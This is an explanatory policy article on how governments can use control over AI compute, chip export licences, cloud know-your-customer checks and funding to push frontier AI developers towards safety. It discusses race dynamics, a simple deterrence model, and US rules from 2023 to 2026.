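# How regulators controlling compute and funding can coordinate frontier AI safety

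## What a regulator gains by holding compute or money

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. They all depend on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) and the chips that supply it. Universities and small laboratories often depend on public money too. A government body that controls one of these resources can attach conditions to it, such as a safety test before release or a report on a large training run, and can withhold the resource from recipients that don't comply.

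Resource-based leverage is the influence a regulator has because it can grant, condition or withdraw something a developer needs. It is most attractive when a regulator lacks enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, information and legal powers to detect and punish breaches directly. Governments already use compute for policy ends. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four examples: building national computing capacity, subsidising access to it, restricting chip exports to rival countries, and requiring reports on very large training runs.

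### What developers need compute for

Developers use their chips for research, training and inference. Research means running experiments to find out which methods work. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using large amounts of data, and the size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. Inference means running a finished model to answer users.

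OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. In 2025 about half of that capacity served users and half went to research and training. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, about 70 per cent of its $9.7 billion in expenses. Whoever provides the chips is therefore among such a company's most important suppliers.

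The training run that produces a released model accounts for a minority of a developer's research and development spending on compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 and 22.6 per cent for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. These are dollar figures for three companies, with wide error bars, but they matter for the design of rules. People who discuss compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which a legal duty applies, usually have the final run in mind. Control over chips also covers experiments and unreleased models.

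### Why each developer may spend too little on safety

Safety work uses money and chips that could go into a stronger product. Many of the harms it prevents would fall on outsiders, so a developer provides all the resources for a precaution but gets only part of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as an ordinary market failure and adds that competition makes the choice between speed and safety harder.

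*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that a company that cuts its spending on precautions improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. Its rivals then have a reason to cut too, and the process can continue until winning is barely worth the risk. Two developers are enough to start it. The companies know this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites OpenAI's Charter, in which the company worried that a late race would leave no time for precautions.

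Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the model, the racing labs take 18 months to get from systems that automate machine learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. A single limit on research for all three labs would extend that to 69 months. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from another group's scenario, then sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose that pace.

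According to Gan, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule binding all three labs, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The choice of rule also matters. By Gan's figures, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, but otherwise letting them race, reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under the common limit. A regulator that controls a vital resource and wins full compliance could therefore still achieve little if it imposes the wrong requirement.

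Some behavioural evidence also fits the theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Companies may not behave like participants in a game, but the finding suggests why it is useful to regulate through a shared supplier. A condition on the supply can bind the leader and those behind at the same time, which no developer's own promise can do.

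### Why compute is easier to govern than data or code

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties set compute apart from the other ingredients of AI.

A large AI cluster is detectable because it contains tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts, in buildings that need permits and a grid connection. However, nobody can tell from outside which model is running there.

Compute is also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can disconnect a user. Published algorithms are harder to restrict, as the United States government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption method.

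Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second, but no comparable measure exists for researchers' talent. Regulators can therefore set workable thresholds for compute. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Some steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, according to a summary of the paper by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

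Ownership of compute has become more concentrated since this list was written. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Excludability looks weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers and other sellers shipped more than 100,000 controlled Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Measurement also has a gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that existing instruments assume a model gains its abilities in one long, concentrated training computation, and that they offer little for governing inference.

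Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from the four properties. The first is visibility, or knowing who is developing what. A government might, for instance, require cloud companies to report very large training runs. The second is allocation, or changing who gets compute, for instance by giving university researchers time on a public machine. The third is enforcement, or responding to a breach, most simply by cutting off the supply of compute.

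More ambitious forms of enforcement would build the limit into the hardware, with chips that cannot be linked in large numbers or that stop working when a digital licence expires. Sastry and colleagues (2024) call these ideas highly speculative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found that policy instruments rely on an undemonstrated assumption that such controls are feasible. Several of the 2024 paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy.

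### The levers and who holds them

**Chip licences.** An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or access to it, to a foreign country or person. The state controls this permission but does not own the chips, so its position goes from strong to weak once they are delivered. The chips keep working whatever their owner does. The state can still refuse the next shipment, which matters to a developer that needs to keep buying.

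**Cloud access.** Cloud companies rent out computing capacity and can suspend a customer at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, as Epoch AI notes, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use computing fleets owned by their parent companies. A condition on rented compute would therefore constrain some rivals far more than others, unless it also covered compute that a company supplies to itself. Because cloud companies earn money from every customer they accept, Sastry and colleagues would have public rules determine who qualifies and leave the companies to enforce them. The companies would first need know-your-customer checks to establish who their customers are.

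**Grants and public computing time.** A public body that gives out money or computing time can attach conditions to the agreement. Most recipients are academics, non-profit groups and young companies that cannot pay market prices. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and losing a public grant would barely affect a company of that size.

**Payment for evaluations.** A regulator can fund evaluators, the public or private bodies that test a developer's models or safeguards. This funding affects how likely a breach is to be detected. Who pays also matters, because an evaluator that depends on fees from the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy.

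### Writing a policy and enforcing it

A body that writes policy decides what developers ought to do, but it may have no power to enter an office, demand a document or impose a fine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares governance, enforcement and verification to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. A standards institute with forty experts and no inspectors has only one of these three functions, or perhaps two.

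A safety institute can rely on other bodies for the powers it lacks. Suppose it publishes a safety test, and a public computing centre requires users to pass it as a condition of access. An independent evaluator runs the test, and the centre suspends any user who fails. The institute's policy then has a consequence without the institute having to punish anyone. Sastry and colleagues sketch a commercial version in which a developer planning a large deployment must submit audit results before a cloud company provides the capacity. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats cloud companies as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for rules that others write.

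The holder of the resource has its own interests, which weakens the arrangement. A cloud company wants revenue, and a licensing office must consider trade and military policy. If the holder decides that a suspension would harm those interests too much, the policy body usually cannot overrule it.

### How large the threat has to be

Whether a regulator's control of compute or money changes a developer's behaviour depends on how the developer's gain from skipping a safety measure compares with its expected loss. Let B be the gain, in money saved or months gained on a rival. Let q be the chance that somebody detects the breach, and w the chance that the regulator then withdraws the resource. Let L be the developer's loss if that happens. L is easy to overstate because the developer can turn to its outside option, the best substitute available, and so loses only the difference in value between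 the resource and that substitute.

A developer that skips the measure gains B for certain and loses L with probability q × w. It does better by complying when

**q × w × L ≥ B**

This is a simplification, and none of the works above states it in this form. It assumes that the developer cares only about expected money and that withdrawal is the only penalty. Fines or lawsuits would increase the left side. Faulty tests would reduce it, because a developer that may lose its chips even when it complies has less to gain from complying.

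In an invented example, skipping a test saves a developer $100 million. The regulator has a 50% chance of detecting the breach and follows through on 40% of the breaches it detects, so a breach leads to withdrawal one time in five. To deter the breach, the developer's loss from withdrawal, L, must therefore be at least $500 million. If the regulated supply is worth $900 million to the developer and the best substitute is worth $400 million, L is exactly $500 million, which just meets the condition.

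A new supplier then makes the developer an offer worth $650 million. The developer still values the original supply at $900 million, but losing it would now cost only $250 million, so the expected penalty drops to $50 million. To compensate, the regulator would have to detect every breach or double its rate of follow-through to 0.8.

| Illustrative case | q | w | L | Expected loss | Does it outweigh a gain of $100 million? |
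|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | $500 million | $100 million | Just |
| Substitute supplier halves L | 0.5 | 0.4 | $250 million | $50 million | No |
| Regulator reluctant to act | 0.5 | 0.1 | $500 million | $25 million | No |

Alternative sources of compute do appear. SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. It also estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so others hold a good deal of hardware. The estimate doesn't show how much of that hardware a developer could rent at short notice in blocks large enough for frontier work.

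The reluctant regulator in the table is a harder case because it may have good reasons to be reluctant. A government may run its own services on the developer's models, or fear that a rival country will pull ahead. A cloud company that suspends its largest customer loses that revenue. Developers can see this and will take the threat less seriously. With w at 0.1, L would have to reach $2 billion before a developer would gain by complying.

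Regulators also tend to be less likely to impose a sanction (w) when it would cause a larger loss (L). Cutting off all of a developer's compute might cost it $2 billion, but if the regulator would do so in only one detected case in twenty, the expected loss at the same 50% detection rate is $50 million. Suspending part of its capacity might cost it $400 million, and if the regulator would do so in six detected cases out of ten, the expected loss is $120 million. The smaller sanction deters more, which is an argument for penalties that start low and rise with repeated breaches.

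B, the gain from skipping a precaution, can also change. If developers behave like the participants in the race experiment, B looks largest to whoever is behind. If it doubles to $200 million for a trailing company, the L needed to deter that company also doubles, to $1 billion, while the same rule is still enough to deter the leader.

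## Customer checks by cloud providers

In 2023 no United States law required cloud companies to identify customers before renting them advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that this left a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because Chinese customers would then turn to suppliers that the American government cannot influence. They proposed instead that cloud companies run know-your-customer checks, as banks do, on anyone who rents enough compute to train a frontier model.

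### The 2023 proposal, step by step

The scheme starts with a compute threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the level used to train the largest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost about $50 million to train by the estimate they cite. Only a handful of models would have met it. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It could lower the threshold if algorithms became more efficient, because developers would need less compute to reach the same abilities, or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

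A provider can measure a customer's use without looking at the customer's data, because it bills by the chip-hour. Some customers buy compute gradually, so the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, since an order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and usually involves negotiations with a sales team.

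For the identity check, the provider would collect the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25 per cent of it. It would check these details against government registers and ask in broad terms what the compute was for. If the customer planned to sublet the compute, the provider would look into the subtenants too.

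The provider would also record every decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold, and would watch for changes in use, such as a customer that had said it would run a finished model but appeared to be training a new one. The provider would report a customer to the government only if it matched a high-risk profile. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggest include unclear funding sources, a request for far more compute than leading models normally need, and inclusion on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

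The last step is refusal of service. The government could order a provider to pause or stop supplying a customer that broke the rules, and export rules would require a licence to supply above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. These measures concern who the customer is, and a well-identified company can still be careless. Because the scheme would otherwise attach no safety condition to compute, Egan and Heim add that if the government made the industry's 2023 voluntary safety commitments compulsory, providers could demand confirmation of safe development practices before granting access.

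### Lessons from banking

American banks have had to report large transactions since the 1970s. Regulators did not enforce this duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, banks reported much more and their customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should show early that they are willing to fine cloud companies heavily. A $500,000 fine would be too small today. It equals 1 per cent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, and a provider would lose far more by turning away a customer training a model of that size.

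A published compute threshold tempts customers to split their compute use into smaller amounts to stay below it. Some bank customers did the same with their money because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Congress later made this a crime.

Checking customers is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget funded 350 staff at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules. A compute scheme would cover a few large providers and a few of their customers, so it should cost much less. The scheme would reduce the enforcement capacity a regulator needs, but the government would still need people to check that providers were doing their job. Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department, with spot checks and perhaps rewards for whistleblowers.

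### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out four roles for cloud companies. As securers, they protect data centres and the models inside them from theft. As record keepers, they store information about customers and their compute use, which investigators may need after an accident. As verifiers, they compare what customers declare with what the chips appear to be doing. As enforcers, they limit or cut off access.

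Providers already do much of this for business reasons. They keep records for billing and can close an account whenever they choose. Their security can probably stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. Verification is harder because it depends on what a provider can observe.

| Information | Does the provider already collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
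| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer can have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the customer is training a model or running one |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | The same, more precisely |
| The customer's code and data | No | Which model, training data or safety test is involved |

A large training run tends to follow a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and communicate little with the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect data on this kind of activity. They also cite researchers who trained software on a public dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs to distinguish ten kinds of AI model, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy.

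That result may not hold in commercial data centres, where hardware and software vary more. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads and should report ten of them. Software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would correctly flag nine or ten of those, but also about 50 that did not need reporting.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. A provider cannot tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test without looking at the developer's code and data, and cloud companies promise not to do that except for maintenance or when legally required. Confidential computing might eventually help by using a protected part of the chip to certify one fact about a computation, such as a test result, while keeping everything else secret. In 2024 these techniques had not yet been fully validated in commercial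 use.

### Estimating a training run from the bill

A provider can estimate a customer's compute by multiplying four numbers:

**total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds of use**

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this speed:

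10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bill, and the speed from the manufacturer, so it must assume only the utilisation. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider can be sure that this customer did not reach 10^26 FLOP on these machines.

It is harder to tell whether the customer trained a single model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, because the customer's bill also covers experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim suggest that total use could be two to four times what the training run itself requires. By that estimate, the run took about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could be above or below the threshold. To find out, the provider would have to classify the workload or ask the customer.

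The same calculation shows how much warning a provider would get. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 289 days, passing the 80 per cent mark on day 232. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 29 days, with less than six days for the final 20 per cent. For the largest customers, the provider would have to complete its checks before the work began.

### The United States attempt

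Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained three reporting duties related to compute. Developers had to report their own training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including the results of safety tests and the steps they took to protect the model from theft. Owners of computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations if they exceeded 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who used their services to train a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

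President Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the duty on cloud companies. He invoked it in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). The act lets a president control transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, but it gave him no similar power over American customers. The order didn't explain how officials would verify what developers reported about themselves. Heim and colleagues suggested using the cloud companies' records for this.

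On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The proposal combined the new order with Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which was about foreign hackers who rent American servers, so it was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. It covered almost any rented computing service, including free trials, and required identity checks no matter how little compute a customer used.

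Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from all customers. They would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Each company could have designed its own procedure, but would have had to describe it in writing for inspection and say when it would refuse or close an account. The Secretary of Commerce could also have restricted accounts for particular foreign hackers, or for customers in countries from which many attacks came.

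The proposal would separately require providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks, and to report the customer's identity and the training run. Providers could not avoid this duty by ignoring signs of such training, because the Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable. The Secretary would decide which technical features made a model reportable and update the list. Breaches could lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's note on the proposal, *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*.

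The proposal would have done little to coordinate the leading American developers. A provider would have had to verify OpenAI or Anthropic only if a foreign person controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. Heim and colleagues point out that the government would also have had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model that nobody had yet misused.

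Executive Order 14110, the order behind the reports on large training runs, was revoked on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025). Executive Order 13984, the order behind the identity checks, appears to still be in force, since the 27 March 2026 notice continuing the cyber emergency lists it among the measures taken under that emergency (Federal Register, 2026).

In February 2026 an unofficial index, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), showed no final rule matching the proposed one. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that cloud companies have never had to carry out the checks. If so, the experience of banks remains a better guide to how cloud companies would behave than anything from the AI industry.

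### Privacy and competition

When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents predicted that capable hackers would get around identity checks, and others predicted that foreign customers would switch to foreign suppliers. In April 2024 the i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, joined other associations in asking the department to reconsider its proposal. Customers have reason to worry about what governments would do with the information. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the United States government used its surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the agreements did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

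Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme for frontier AI would affect a small number of large companies, while laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. Providers would use measurements they already collect, without opening customers' files, and could contact the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. For a customer in an allied country, they could report to that customer's government instead of the American one.

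This is a good answer to the fear of mass surveillance, but it applies to a narrower scheme than the one the Commerce Department proposed. Personal data also remains a problem. Even when the customer is a company, Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and owners. Heim and colleagues accept that any scheme would have to comply with existing privacy law.

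### When the provider is not independent

Some customers use several providers, so no single provider sees all their work. Providers could compare records, but they would have to protect customers' secrets, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Heim and colleagues think the problem is manageable for frontier models because few companies can supply enough compute.

Some developers, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, have parent companies that own the data centres, so no outside supplier can check or refuse them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to in-house compute, so that a company could not escape them by saying it has no customer. Egan and Heim thought this would probably require a new executive order. Even then, the company would be reporting on itself, and the regulator would need inspections or whistleblowers to verify its reports.

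Even when a developer rents its compute, the cloud provider may not be independent of it. Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon does with Anthropic, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. A provider with a stake in a developer benefits from the developer's progress, so both have a reason to hide a breach. If the provider reports only half of the breaches it notices, the developer's expected penalty falls by half.

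Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and perhaps limits on the closest partnerships. They would also consider licensing providers and making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. A cloud company that failed to police its customers would then risk losing its own chip supply. But the government would have to be willing to withhold chips from some of the largest companies in the country.

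## United States export licences for AI chips

The Commerce Department seems never to have finished its rule on cloud customers, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has power over exports of the chips themselves. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS require a licence to export a listed item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. BIS can also change these rules without first asking for public comment. Between January 2025 and November 2026, it issued three very different rules on AI chips, each with its own conditions for the data centres that receive the chips.

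### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, BIS doubles the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second at its peak, in trillions, and multiplies the result by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. BIS adds the TPPs of a group of chips to get their aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP measures speed, whereas the FLOP count of a training run keeps growing for as long as the chips run.

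BIS (2025) put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, including US allies. It also restricted exports of some unpublished model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model (The Paypers, *BIS issues interim final rule*, 2025).

Each customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, an amount the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. According to the legal news service JD Supra, the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached that limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

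A data-centre operator that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user and receive them without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies from a list of trusted countries could get one approval to build almost anywhere, with limits on their computing power in each region. Companies from most other countries could get a narrower, national approval. BIS asked operators for a credible plan or a good record on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Operators also had to show how they would respect human rights and have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. The trade publication Capacity reported that an earlier version of the programme, from October 2024, included regular reports to BIS and on-site inspections.

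This made easier access to chips conditional on conduct, since an operator had to accept security duties to get it and could lose it by neglecting them. But BIS never tested the arrangement. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, though it did not formally remove the text until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the removal eliminated the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the small-buyer exemption and the validated end-user scheme for data centres.

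Some restrictions predated the Diffusion Rule and outlasted it. Exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*).

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such licences. It now decides each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 (15,832 TPP) and AMD's MI325X (20,919) qualify, but Nvidia's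 newer B200 (about 36,000) does not.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. It must also certify that the total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau does not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. If American customers had bought 400,000 H200s, exporters could send up to 200,000 to China. The cap will stop rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

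The Chinese buyer must also describe how it checks its customers to prevent military users and other barred parties from using the chips over the internet. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name.

An independent laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. If BIS withdraws its approval of a laboratory, exporters who use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. These terms are fairly strict, although the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory.

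The laboratory tests only whether the chip is as fast as the application claims, and nobody tests an AI model. BIS announced in *News and Updates* that testing would verify a product's "performance and security", but the rule itself lists processing speed, memory and connections between chips.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that BIS has since allowed limited shipments of H200s. The more lenient treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS still refuses the licence by default.

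### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

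BIS responded with a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the sender knows is providing, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

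BIS gives 19 November 2026 as the publication date of its interim final rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule took effect on publication, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS released the text on 16 November. Other sources give different dates. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS issued the rule on 15 November, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported on 17 November that the rule had taken effect immediately.

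### How much hardware the threshold allows

To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by a chip's TPP:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96**

A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold with its 758th H100. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) gives the equivalent numbers for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
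| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is far below what a frontier developer uses. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers much ordinary commercial work as well as the training of leading models. It exempts only data centres that provide computing power solely for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, and only if the exporter reports the arrangement.

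BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, even when they are linked only digitally. A customer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators might stay below the threshold. If the customer connected those chips for one training run, BIS could argue that the data centres were linked.

### What a seller has to find out

As in the bureau's 2024 proposal for cloud companies, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under the new rule, to show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller should obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

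Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 B200 chips, and the seller asks who will use them. If the operator says that a subsidiary of a Chinese company will rent 400, the seller needs a licence, because 400 chips at 36,000 TPP each total 14,400,000 TPP. If the subsidiary will rent only 300, the total is 10,800,000 TPP and this control does not apply. If the operator won't say, the seller has to find out another way, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

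Because of the presumption, BIS does not have to prove what a seller knew about a company two steps removed from it, and a data centre that keeps its customers secret has trouble buying chips. The presumption does less against a data centre that gives false answers, because the seller then has plausible documents and BIS has to discover that they are wrong.

The duty continues after delivery. If the Chinese subsidiary later expands from 300 chips to 400, the Japanese operator must obtain BIS's permission, even though no chip has moved. The seller must warn the operator of this at the time of sale. The same control covers indirect access, for example when a permitted customer rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a restricted company. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

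Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to continue. A slow decision by BIS could therefore interrupt a lawful service. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not define "significant", although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold.

### The five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. Fedasiuk points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. He finds Brazil harder to explain, but mentions its growing computing capacity and its weak rules on disclosing who runs a business.

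Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. The Secretary of Commerce can extend the requirement to more countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department could also restrict US imports from it or blacklist companies.

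### Whether the law covers rented computing power

BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider does not ship any goods, software or technology to the customer. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered regulating such services as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it had no authority to do so. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes this history as a sign that BIS may be claiming a power Congress has not given it.

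In the bureau's defence, the rule applies to chips already subject to American export law and concerns what happens to them. BIS calls it a logical extension of existing controls, which have long depended on an item's end use as well as its destination. The bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within a foreign country, which the 2018 act covers. The act also authorises any other action needed to carry it out that no other law forbids.

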